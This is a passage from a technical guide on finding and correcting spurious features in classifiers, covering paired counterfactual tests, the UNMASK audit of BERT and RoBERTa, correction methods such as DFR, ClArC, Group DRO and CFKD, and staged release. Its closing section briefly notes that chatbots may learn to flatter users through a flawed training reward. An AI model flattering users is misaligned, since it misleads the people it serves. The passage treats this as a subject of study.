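| 2 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 0.00006 | 0.000075 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

If every lower-ranked group also misses its limit, the operator keeps three groups. Holding every group to the strictest limit, 0.000025, would leave only the template. The guarantee holds when the groups are independent or overlap in certain ways.

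The other remedy is to repeat the measurement on data that played no part in the search. An operator can draw these new cases directly from the suspected groups. If the insurer labelled 20 new claims from each of the 32 unlucky groups, it would expect fewer than one group to show four or more errors again. A sample of 20 new template claims, which the model gets wrong half the time, would show that many errors 99.9% of the time. The new labels also give a fairer estimate of the error rate, because the search favoured groups that happened to look bad.

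### Editing the signal and comparing pairs

A counterfactual edit changes one suspected signal in an input without changing the correct answer. If the prediction changes, the model probably depends on that signal. The operator makes the same edit to many inputs and compares the model's predictions before and after.

To test the claims model, the insurer draws 400 recent template claims at random and copies each one onto a neutral template, a common form with an ordinary fraud rate. Everything the claimant wrote stays the same. Changing the template doesn't change whether a claim is fraudulent, so the insurer needs no labels. The model flags 360 of the originals and 140 of the edited versions.

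| | Edited: flagged | Edited: not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original: flagged | 132 | 228 |
| Original: not flagged | 8 | 32 |

The 132 claims flagged both times and the 32 flagged neither time don't help to show whether the template matters. If it had no effect, the other 236 should have changed in either direction about equally often. Instead, 228 lost their flag and 8 gained one. McNemar's test compares these two counts, b and c:

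McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (228 − 8)² / 236 ≈ 205

If there were no effect, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 205 is very strong evidence of an effect. It doesn't measure how large the effect is, because with enough pairs even a drop of a tenth of a percentage point would produce a large statistic. Here, the share of claims flagged fell from 90% to 35%, a drop of 55 percentage points with a margin of error of about 5 points.

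The copying itself might have changed some predictions, for instance by altering the spacing of the text. A control edit tests this by repeating the procedure without removing the signal. The insurer copies the same 400 claims onto blank copies of their original template. This time 9 claims lose their flag and 7 gain one, which gives a statistic of 0.25. Copying occasionally changes a prediction, but it does not consistently add or remove flags. The model might also react to any change of form, which the insurer could test by moving ordinary claims from one neutral form to another.

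Pairing matters most when effects are small. In the control, the share of claims flagged fell by half a percentage point, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Two separate samples of 400 claims would have given a margin of about 4 points, because ordinary differences between claims would have added noise.

The whole experiment takes only 1,200 predictions, so a hosted model's customer can run it too.

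Investigators need labels to measure harm, because a model's dependence on the template does not by itself establish harm. Suppose they find that half of the 400 claims are fraudulent. With the original template, the model makes 200 errors, wrongly flagging 180 honest claims and missing 20 frauds. With the neutral template, it might make 90 errors, wrongly flagging 15 honest claims and missing 75 frauds. The edit prevents most of the wrong flags, but the model misses more fraud because it had been relying on the template where it could have used better evidence.

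An operator can also add the signal to inputs that lack it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted a source tag onto a picture of a car. The claims model flags about 39 of every 400 ordinary claims. If it flagged many more after the operator put those claims on the suspect template, the template would be enough to make the model flag claims that otherwise look honest.

### Automating the search and the edits

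*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this whole sequence for text classifiers. Its main experiment uses natural language inference, in which the model labels whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The experiment tests two small language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), because earlier research had established which shortcuts each one used.

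1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never" or "no" in the second sentence.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, looks for mistakes in the code, and GPT-4o rewrites the rules that fail. Software merges near-duplicates, which reduces 625 proposals to 172 distinct rules.
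3. Software tests each rule against each of the three labels, controls the false discovery rate and repeats the test on held-out examples. It then groups overlapping rules and keeps the ten with the best scores for strength, frequency and precision.
4. Software checks whether the trained model overuses each rule's associated label. It looks at examples that fit the rule but have a different correct label, and compares how often the model predicts the associated label there and on examples that don't fit the rule.
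5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The rule's own code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the right answer without being told what it should be.
6. Software measures how far the model's probability for the associated label falls after the edit. A rule passes if the average fall is at least 3 percentage points and statistically significant.

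Writing the patterns as code lets the same rule search the data, check the edits and later sort examples for a correction. The third step needs statistical control because it tests 172 rules against three labels, which makes 516 comparisons. If no rule predicted anything, about 26 of them would still pass at the 5% level by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure set a stricter limit, a p-value of about 0.004.

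All ten rules passed the check in step 4 for both models, but fewer passed the edit test. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of the label on examples with and without the pattern.

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average fall (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | 106 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over half of the words shared | Follows | 3.2 | 188 | 13.2 | Yes | Yes |
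| Over 40% overlap in vocabulary | Follows | 3.1 | 141 | 11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 421 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradicts | 5.6 | 152 | 8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.3 | 93 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.4 | 78 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
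| "And" or "but", then "never" or "always" | Contradicts | 3.4 | 75 | 6.7 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes in the two sentences | Contradicts | 8.1 | 47 | 10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.0 | 27 | 7.4 | No | No |

The edits confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and these were the same rules in all three training runs of each model. For the three rules that affected only BERT, RoBERTa's average change was below the 3-point minimum. Because both models had learned from the same examples, containing the same correlations, an audit of the training data alone would not have revealed this difference.

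The rule with the strongest correlation failed the test for both models, but this is weak evidence that they ignore the pattern it describes. Its average fall of 7.4 points was larger than the falls for two rules that passed for BERT. The test had only 27 pairs, and Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. About 80 pairs would have raised that chance to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. Ravuru and Srivastava think the models probably ignore the pattern, but the data are also compatible with a moderate effect.

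They then used the confirmed rules to sort the training examples into groups and correct the models. In the table, HANS is a test set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shared words. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, and each of its groups combines a label with one of eight identities a comment may mention.

| Measure | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
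|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HANS | 52.4% | 65.0% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments | 59.0% | 71.8% | 55.7% | 72.1% |

For CivilComments, the best correction retrained only the last layer of each network on balanced groups. An earlier study reached 70.1% with the same general method, but it needed people to label the identities. The rules recovered six of the eight identities without such labels, missing "male" and "female".

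These figures come from the correction methods that had the best test results out of several tried, so they probably overstate the approach's benefit a little. The method that did best on HANS was among the worst on CivilComments. The corrections also did not remove the dependence completely. On BERT's sentence-pair task, the methods that retrained with balanced groups reduced the average effect of the edits by only about 60%.

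One full run, from the search to the edits, cost about $10 in language model fees, so price is not much of an obstacle. A more serious limitation is that code can only express patterns in the visible text, such as words, counts and lengths, and can't easily express a topic or a writing style. The search stages also found formatting and length patterns in data for testing reward models, but whether any model used them was not checked.

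The experiment also can't show which signals are spurious. In CivilComments, removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 percentage points, but most people would consider an insult good evidence that a comment is toxic.

### When an edit changes the right answer

A paired test is valid only if the edit doesn't change the correct answer. If an edit turns a contradiction into something milder, the prediction should change, and the test will wrongly count that change as reliance on a shortcut.

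Ravuru and Srivastava had a person check 100 accepted edits. Of the 50 sentence-pair edits, 45 kept the right answer on a strict count, as did 49 of the 50 edits to comments. The five sentence-pair failures were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely". Even so, if BERT's probability for the original label fell by 50 points on a tenth of the pairs, the average would fall by 5 points, most of the 6.7-point effect of the weakest confirmed rule. RoBERTa received the same edits, and its predictions hardly moved for the rule that pairs "there" or "is" with "no" or "none". This gives some reassurance, because altered answers should have affected both models.

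An edit can also remove too little of the suspected signal. In one published example, the first sentence says that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the second denies it using "neither" and "no one". The edited version of the second sentence says that the temples "cannot" take that form. It still contradicts the first sentence, but the code counts the negation as removed because "cannot" is not on its word list. A model that responds to negation in general would still respond to "cannot", so the test would understate its dependence on negation.

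Edits to forms and images raise the same problem. If the suspect template has a box for witnesses and the neutral one doesn't, copying a claim to the neutral template may delete evidence about the accident. Before running the test, the insurer can have investigators judge a few dozen pairs of original and edited claims without telling them which is which, then discard any kind of edit that changes their verdict.

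### When the edited input looks unnatural

A model's prediction may also change because the edited input is unlike anything in its training data. Blanking out part of an X-ray leaves a black rectangle, and deleting every negation can leave odd sentences. A changed prediction after such an edit doesn't show that the model relies on what was removed. It is safer to replace the signal with a realistic alternative, and to run a control edit that looks equally strange but leaves the signal in place.

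This problem is broader in medical tests of language models. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, points out that the test data often differ from routine clinical records in structure and completeness. A model might fail on an altered exam question but handle real notes well, or the reverse.

One way to find out is to run the test in both settings. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* does this with 16 language models. It first checks whether their answers to multiple-choice medical questions withstand adversarial changes, then whether any weakness also appears in open-ended health conversations. The models with stated dates range from GPT-4o (August 2024) to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025). The newest of these was about 18 months old by December 2026, so current models may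 not share their weaknesses. BERT and RoBERTa responded differently even after training on the same examples, so an operator should rerun a paired test whenever the model changes.

### When signals stand in for one another

Removing a signal may not change the model's predictions, because the model can get the same information elsewhere. Suppose the claims model used both the form's layout and a version number printed on it, and either was enough to trigger a flag. If the insurer copied a claim onto a neutral layout but kept the old number, or changed only the number, the claim would still be flagged. The insurer would see the effect only by changing both.

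This may explain one of Ravuru and Srivastava's results from applying the same procedure to models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. On the larger of two datasets, they tested eight sets of words, such as "stupid" and "terrible", and found that removing them moved the model's probability by an average of only 0.7 points. They had expected no effect, because such words are part of what the task measures, not a shortcut. But a review that is still negative after losing one harsh word usually contains others. When they instead erased the information about all eight sets from the model's internal activity, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The model evidently used the wording of the reviews, even though no single set of words was essential.

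Removing several signals at once avoids this problem but makes it harder to tell which one mattered. Ravuru and Srivastava usually removed all the patterns in an example at once, so the effect they report for each pattern may be partly due to others. When they removed one pattern at a time from the online comments, nine of the ten effects on BERT remained, but exclamations such as interjections no longer had a clear effect.

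Some stand-ins for a signal cannot be edited separately from it. Drenkow and colleagues audited 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for language that stigmatises patients. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty predicted the label better than the patient's race or sex did. But every obstetrics patient in the data was female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied only on specialty could therefore still treat patients differently by race or sex. Changing a patient's recorded race or sex would not reveal this, so the operator would also have to compare the model's error rates across race and sex groups.

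## Correcting the model and releasing the change

An operator who has confirmed that a model depends on a spurious feature can often limit the harm within hours, but removing the dependence takes longer. The table lists the main remedies, roughly from quickest to slowest. A customer of a hosted model can usually apply only the first two, because the others require access to the model's weights or training data.

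| Remedy | What it needs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Send affected cases to people | A way to recognise the cases, and enough reviewers | Cases take longer, and the model doesn't improve |
| Remove the signal from the inputs | Software that can edit every affected input | Useful evidence may disappear with the signal |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced groups | Weights, and some cases sorted by group | Accuracy in the large groups may fall |
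| Suppress the signal's direction inside the network | Weights, and examples with and without the signal | The network may lose useful information that overlaps with the signal |
| Rebalance the data and retrain the whole network | All the training data, sorted by group | The network may memorise the smallest groups |
| Add altered examples that a teacher has judged | Weights, training data, a generator and an expert | Unrealistic examples may teach new mistakes |

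### Measures that leave the model unchanged

In the invented claims model, 2,000 claims a day use the suspect template. At ten minutes a claim, reviewing them all would take 42 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing only the 1,800 that the model flags would take 38 people and could prevent the 900 wrong flags, but not the 100 missed frauds. Cancelling every flag on a template claim instead would clear 900 honest claimants but let through all 1,000 frauds, so the total would stay at 1,000 errors a day.

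Software could also copy each template claim onto a neutral form before the model reads it. In the paired test on 400 template claims, this cut the model's errors from 200 to 90. If the same held for all 2,000 daily template claims, errors would fall from 1,000 to 450 a day, but the missed frauds among them would rise from 100 to 375. Only retraining can teach the model to use better evidence. Copying would also fail if the model could still recognise the template from something else, such as a version number in the text.

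### Correcting plain overfitting

When a model has fitted accidents of its training sample, its builder has three standard remedies. The first is more training data from the same source, because chance patterns tend to disappear in a larger sample. The second is regularisation, which discourages complicated rules. A common form, weight decay, adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = average loss on the training cases + β × Σ θⱼ²

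Here the θⱼ are the model's weights, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A network often needs large weights to fit a few odd cases, so penalizing large weights makes it less likely to fit them. If β is too large, the model also misses real patterns.

The third remedy is early stopping. The builder measures the model's error on validation data after each pass through the training data, and keeps the version with the lowest error. If the validation error after the first five passes is 6.0%, 4.8%, 4.3%, 4.5% and 5.1%, while the training error keeps falling, the builder keeps the version from the third pass.

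These remedies do little against a spurious feature. More claims from the same period would show the same link between the template and fraud, as does the validation data used for early stopping. Weight decay affects all parts of the input alike, and *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) points out that a penalty heavy enough to suppress a shortcut also makes it much harder to learn the right features.

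### Retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a network, which turns the features computed by earlier layers into an answer. The method assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the right features and that the problem is the last layer giving too much weight to the spurious one. The builder collects equal numbers of cases from every group, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and retrains the last layer on them.

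The insurer can start with the 400 template claims that investigators labelled for the paired test, half of which are honest. Adding 200 fraudulent and 200 honest claims on other forms makes a balanced set of 800 claims that were not used to train the network. Half of these claims are fraudulent, compared with 7% of all claims, so the builder would also have to reset the score at which the model flags a claim. The insurer would need new template claims to test the result.

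The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, which is a serious problem when several spurious features divide the data into smaller groups. Someone also has to sort the cases by group, though two recent methods try to avoid this.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for what cases with different labels have in common when the network gives them the same answer. The claims model flags fraudulent and honest template claims alike, so the network activity they share probably represents the template. The method finds a few directions in the network's activity that produce the shared answer on their own. It then retrains the last layer to answer correctly while making those directions useless for predicting the label. Zheng and colleagues run it on held-out data because a network may have memorised its training cases and make few revealing mistakes on them.

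*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the network's activity on each case with the average for that case's class. A case that lies closer to another class's average probably belongs to a small group that contradicts the spurious feature. The method uses these inferred groups to estimate what the class average would be in balanced data, moves the activity towards that estimate, and retrains the classifier. It runs in a few minutes, and the paper reports an average improvement of 20% in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training. It works only if the spurious feature influences the network's activity more than the genuine evidence does.

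Correction methods that train without group labels can still need them for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many correction methods, including some that train without these labels, and uses worst-group accuracy to choose the final version of each. An operator who chooses the same way needs validation cases labeled by group.

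### Suppressing a direction inside the network

If a direction in the network's activity represents the spurious feature, the builder can remove or penalise that direction. The builder can do this by switching off sparse autoencoder features, or by using Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that use a concept activation vector.

The projective version, P-ClArC, gives every case the same amount of the feature. If a is the activity for one case, v is the direction with length 1, and z is the average activity for cases without the feature, the corrected activity is

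a′ = a − ((a − z) · v) × v

In the earlier two-number example, the template's direction was (0.8, 0.6) and claims on other forms averaged (2, 2). A template claim with activity (7, 4) scores 8.0 along that direction, while the average for other forms is 2.8. The difference is 5.2, so the correction subtracts 5.2 × (0.8, 0.6), which leaves (2.84, 0.88). The claim now scores 2.8, so later layers cannot use this direction to recognise the template.

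The builder may then need to retrain the later layers, but must keep the earlier ones fixed, because retraining them could shift the template to a different direction. The projection applies to every case, including those without the feature. If evidence of fraud lies partly along the same direction, the model loses some of that evidence too.

The "right reason" version, RR-ClArC, leaves the activity alone and changes the training loss:

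loss = ordinary loss + λ × (gradient of the score · v)²

The term in brackets is the model's sensitivity to the concept. At a sensitivity of 11, the penalty is 121λ, and halving the sensitivity cuts the penalty to about 30λ. Builders can apply the penalty only to particular classes, which helps if a feature is spurious for one class and legitimate for another.

Ghitu and colleagues apply a similar penalty to the input itself. People mark the irrelevant parts of some training examples, such as the corner of an X-ray that contains a hospital tag, and the training loss penalises sensitivity to those parts. Because a gradient can change sharply after a tiny change to the input, the method penalises the largest gradient it can find within small changes to the marked parts. Ghitu and colleagues found that marking 20% of the training examples could be enough.

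### Retraining the whole network

Rebalancing the training data addresses the cause most directly, but it can be difficult, as in the claims model. Of its 100,000 training claims, 2,000 used the template, and 1,900 of those (95%) were fraudulent. If 7% of all the training claims were fraudulent, then 5,100 of the 98,000 claims on other forms were frauds, or 5.2%. To make the template uninformative, the builder has to lower its fraud rate to 5.2% as well. Doing this by discarding frauds would leave only five or six of the 1,900, alongside the 100 honest template claims.

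Weighting keeps every claim, but each honest template claim would count as about 19 claims and each fraudulent one as about an eighteenth of a claim. A large network could then memorise the 100 heavily weighted claims without learning what makes a claim honest. Collecting more honest template claims is safer. An operator can do this, unlike a builder with a fixed dataset, because about 1,000 more arrive every day.

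*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports an example of rebalancing on the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds. Software guessed which pictures belonged to the small groups, and retraining gave those pictures more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the two large groups lost between one and two percentage points. The software put about twice as many pictures in the small groups as belonged there, but giving extra weight to an ordinary picture does little harm. The result comes from one training run on one dataset.

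Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, whereas Group DRO looks for the model f that solves

minimise over f: the maximum over groups g of (average loss of f in group g)

In the earlier bird example, if the loss is the error rate, ordinary training would choose the background rule because its average error is 2%, compared with 3% for the rule that judges the bird. Group DRO would choose the rule that judges the bird because its worst-group error is 3%, compared with 100% for the background rule.

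The training algorithm uses all the groups at every step and gradually gives more weight to those with high losses. The model usually does worse on new cases from small groups than on their training cases, so the algorithm can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n cases, where C is a setting the builder chooses. The addition for a group of 8 cases is then seven times as large as for a group of 392.

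A network that has memorised its whole training set has almost no loss in any group, so it satisfies the Group DRO objective even if it still relies on the background. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with strong weight decay and early stopping. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training and validation case, which takes much more work than sorting 800 claims for DFR.

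### Adding counterexamples that a teacher has judged

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new cases for the groups that have too few. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the procedure:

1. Software alters a training picture just enough to change the model's answer. An image generator keeps the result realistic, since otherwise a meaningless pattern of pixels might be enough.
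2. A teacher, such as a human expert, decides whether the right answer has changed too.
3. If it hasn't, the model changed its answer for a bad reason. The picture goes into the training data with its original label.
4. The builder retrains the model on the enlarged dataset, and can repeat the whole process.

If a model uses a watermark to recognise smiles, the software might make the watermark on a photo of a neutral face bolder without changing the face. The model then predicts a smile, but the teacher labels the person as not smiling. This produces a new example of a neutral face with a bold watermark, a combination that was rare in the training data.

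The teacher needs to know the task but doesn't need to suspect any particular feature or sort cases into groups. The method can even work when a small group has no training cases at all. To choose between versions of the model, Bender and colleagues use

feedback accuracy = altered validation pictures where the teacher agrees that the answer changed / all altered validation pictures

A high value suggests that the model changes its answer only when the right answer changes. Making and judging the altered pictures takes work. If each of 1,000 pictures is altered in four ways, the teacher has 4,000 to judge, which would take a person about 11 hours at ten seconds each.

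### A comparison with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods in April 2026, under conditions that they chose to resemble medical work, with little data and strong spurious correlations. They used five image datasets:

- Squares: the brightness of a small square is the right evidence, and the brightness of the background is spurious.
- Smiling: the task is to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs, and a watermark's opacity is spurious.
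- Blond: the task is to recognise blond hair, and the person's sex is spurious.
- Camelyon17: the task is to find cancer in tissue, and each hospital's colour cast is spurious.
- Follicles: the task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, and their size is spurious.

The first four came in two versions each, with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the four groups made up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the images, as in the earlier bird example. The asymmetric version had only one 1% group. Each 1% group therefore had eight training and two validation images. The ninth version, Follicles, had 1,507 images and a natural correlation, and its smallest group made up 7.8% of the images.

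The usual checks did not reveal the fault. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected model classified 99.0% of the validation images correctly, but on a test set with groups of equal size, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% in its worst group.

The table shows each method's accuracy on test images, averaged over the four groups, with worst-group accuracy in brackets. All methods except CFKD received correct group labels.

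| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 (1.8) | 52.1 (4.8) | 61.3 (50.3) | 78.6 (37.3) | 79.6 (53.6) | 94.5 (88.3) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 (12.0) | 73.9 (50.0) | 77.1 (58.8) | 85.2 (63.0) | 92.4 (81.0) | 91.5 (78.0) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 (7.3) | 57.5 (34.1) | 56.3 (4.8) | 65.9 (27.6) | 68.7 (32.6) | 79.6 (51.2) |
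| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 (1.0) | 58.2 (1.5) | 64.0 (42.7) | 65.6 (14.3) | 80.5 (65.4) | 86.6 (84.4) |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 (38.2) | 73.1 (35.8) | 73.0 (39.4) | 74.4 (38.8) | 74.5 (55.8) | 79.1 (52.1) |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 (40.6) | 76.9 (41.8) | 77.2 (43.0) | 77.1 (55.8) | 78.6 (66.1) | 87.2 (67.9) |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 (9.2) | 63.2 (23.0) | 72.6 (53.9) | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.3 (68.7) | 78.7 (45.9) |
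| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
| Follicles | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 76.6 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |
| Mean | 64.7 (22.3) | 68.8 (35.8) | 71.3 (48.4) | 75.2 (47.9) | 78.9 (60.5) | 84.1 (63.4) |

CFKD had the best average group accuracy in six of the nine versions, but the best worst-group accuracy in only four. Its lead partly reflects the set-up. A model trained on data with groups of equal size stood in for the human expert as CFKD's teacher, while the other methods had correct group labels but no such teacher. Bender also helped to create CFKD, and both researchers have co-written a paper promoting it.

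DFR, however, was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on data the network hasn't seen. Delzer and Bender wanted every method to start with the same data, so on every dataset except Follicles they used 32 of the original training images, eight per group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, DFR had 93 images per group, and the network initially misclassified 18.4% of them. DFR came second there. An operator who can label fresh cases should expect results closer to those on Follicles.

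Even CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where the average stayed the same and the worst group got worse. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging whether an altered tissue image is realistic requires a pathologist's knowledge. CFKD also took the most computing time. P-ClArC needed only a minute or two of retraining and was the only one of the three explanation-based methods to improve the average on every dataset.

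Some corrections reduced accuracy in the large groups. On symmetric Squares, Group DRO did so while raising accuracy in the small groups from nearly zero to about half. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC improved accuracy in the small groups on the same data without reducing it in the large groups.

### Why the choice of a correction was unreliable

If a small group has only two validation images, a model can score only 0%, 50% or 100% on it, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 percentage points. A model that is right half the time on that group has a 25% chance of getting both images right, so if a builder tries 20 such models, about five will score 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% on the group has a 19% chance of missing at least one image, so the builder may reject it.

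This affected the choice of settings in the comparison. On Follicles, the P-ClArC settings with the best validation score reached an average of 76.6% on the test images, while a slightly different way of estimating the direction would have reached 81.1%. The effect was largest for methods with many settings, such as RR-ClArC, because each extra setting gives a poor model another chance to score well on validation by luck.

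Automatic group labels made the results worse. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with groups they found by clustering heatmaps with Spectral Relevance Analysis, but got no usable labels for four of the nine versions. On symmetric Smiling, the method put 30 images into one of the small groups, and only six of them belonged there. With those labels, RR-ClArC's average fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On some tissue images, the method found a black bar instead of the colour cast. The bar happened to appear in only one class, so it was also a spurious signal, but not the one the researchers were trying to correct.

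The insurer is in a better position because it can recognise the template exactly and label as many template claims as it can afford. If it sets aside 200 honest template claims for validation, the margin of error on that group's accuracy is at most 7 percentage points.

Delzer and Bender cite earlier benchmark studies with mixed results, some of which found that ordinary training did as well as the leading correction methods or better. They note that results often depend on the datasets, the networks and how researchers tune them. Their own conditions left correction methods a lot of room to improve on ordinary training, which scored close to 50% on three of the nine versions. Ravuru and Srivastava's corrections of text classifiers also had mixed results. A builder should therefore include an ordinary model, retrained on the same new data, among the candidates. If it does as well as the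 corrected models in every group, it is the simpler choice.

### Whether the correction is worth its cost

Suppose the corrected claims model makes 200 errors a day on template claims instead of 1,000, but its error rate on the other 998,000 claims rises by 0.05 percentage points. That rise adds 499 errors, so the model makes 800 − 499 = 301 fewer errors a day overall. If the rise were about 0.08 points, the correction would not change the total number of errors.

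The correction's net effect also depends on how common the template is. If the template's use halved to 1,000 claims a day, the correction would prevent 400 errors on those claims and cause about 500 elsewhere. If its use tripled to 6,000, the correction would prevent about 1,900 more errors a day than it caused.

An error count gives a wrong flag and a missed fraud the same weight. Suppose the 200 remaining template errors are 50 wrong flags and 150 missed frauds, and the 499 new errors elsewhere follow the model's usual mix of 80% wrong flags and 20% missed frauds.

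| Change per day | Wrong flags | Missed frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Template claims | −850 | +50 |
| Other claims | +399 | +100 |
| Total | −451 | +150 |

If a missed fraud costs the insurer more than about three times as much as a wrong flag, the correction loses money. The insurer may still want it because it has decided that a form's layout is not evidence about the claim. The correction cuts an honest template user's chance of a wrong flag from 90% to 5% and raises everyone else's chance of an error by 0.05 percentage points.

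Because the insurer can recognise the template, it can largely avoid this trade-off by sending template claims to the corrected model and all others to the old one. This would remove the 800 errors a day without adding the 499, but the insurer would have to maintain two models. This option may not be available when the spurious feature is harder to recognise, such as a hospital's colour cast.

### Testing the corrected version

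Before release, the insurer should repeat the paired test on template claims that weren't used in the correction. If the correction worked, the model should flag nearly the same share of them on the old form as on the neutral one, instead of 90% and 35%. The insurer also needs labels to check the accuracy in each group, because a model that flagged nothing would also flag equal shares.

The corrected model may also rely on a substitute for the layout, such as the version number on the form. The insurer can check by running the earlier field-by-field search on the old and new versions and comparing the results. Fields that have become much more influential are worth examining more closely, both alone and together with the layout.

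Retraining part of a corrected model can undo the correction. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) used Group DRO to train a network to recognise blond hair in photographs where blond men were rare. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.3%. They then kept every layer but the last and trained a new last layer on the original biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as the 40.0% for a network that was never corrected. The earlier layers still carried clear information about sex, which the new last layer could use.

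Deng and colleagues reduced this relapse with a training penalty that brings the average activity for men and women with the same hair colour closer together. With the penalty, the new last layer reached 64.1%, which is still a large fall. An insurer that retrains its model every month should therefore repeat the paired test each time, even if the builders change only the last layer.

### Releasing it in stages

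The next step is to run both versions on live claims while using only the old version's answers. Small differences between the versions can then be measured with far fewer reviews. Estimating one model's error rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 730,000 random reviews. But when two versions give the same yes-or-no answer, they are both right or both wrong, so comparing them only requires reviewing the claims on which they disagree.

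Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 3,501 claims a day outside the template group, with the new version wrong on 2,000 of these and the old one wrong on 1,501. If investigators label a random 1,000 of the disagreements, they can estimate that the new version makes about 500 more errors a day on these claims, give or take 215. The upper limit, about 715, is below the 800 errors that the correction prevents on template claims, so the insurer can be fairly confident that the new version reduces errors overall.

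The insurer can then let the new version decide a random 1% of claims. In a week, that includes about 140 template claims, on which the old version would make about 70 errors and the new one should make about 14. If the new version makes close to 14, the insurer can raise the share in steps to 10%, 50% and 100%. The insurer should decide beforehand what result would stop the release, such as more than 30 errors on those 140 claims, because people who have spent months on a correction may find reasons to excuse a bad result.

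The insurer also needs to be able to restore the old model quickly, so it should keep that model together with its flagging threshold and the software that prepares its inputs. Restoring the old model would bring back the template fault, so the reviewers who handled template claims before the release should stay available until the release is complete. The monitors need new reference data because flags on template claims should fall from 1,800 to about 900 a day, and a monitor that still compared them with the old level would report the correction as a fault.

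Finally, the operator should record what changed and why, which data the builders used, the test results for each group, and who approved the release. Without this record, the next team to retrain the model may not know to test for the template.

### Planning changes in advance

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a medical device that uses AI can describe planned changes when it first applies to sell the device. The agency reviews this plan with the application. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one.

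A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes, the second explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. In its 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA divides the second part into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It also asks makers to link each planned change to the methods that apply to it. These are recommendations, so a maker can use another approach that meets the law.

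A plan for a pneumonia detector might allow retraining on X-rays from more hospitals, as long as accuracy stays above a stated level at each one. This would cover some corrections for a model that recognises hospitals by a metal token. But a maker cannot describe a specific correction for a shortcut that nobody has found, and Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that some changes still require a new application. A maker that discovers an unexpected shortcut may have to wait for a review before releasing the correction.

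The FDA has not finished its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. It published a draft in January 2025 and made the final version a priority for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

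## Tracing an unwanted habit in a language model

An investigator can establish that the hypothetical claims model was wrong to flag an honest claim. A chatbot's answers are harder to judge, because a request for advice or a short story has many acceptable answers. A chatbot may overuse a word or flatter its users without any single answer being one a reviewer would call wrong, so the habit never appears in an error count. The spurious feature may also be in the language model's training reward, which users never see.

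### How a reward picks up a style

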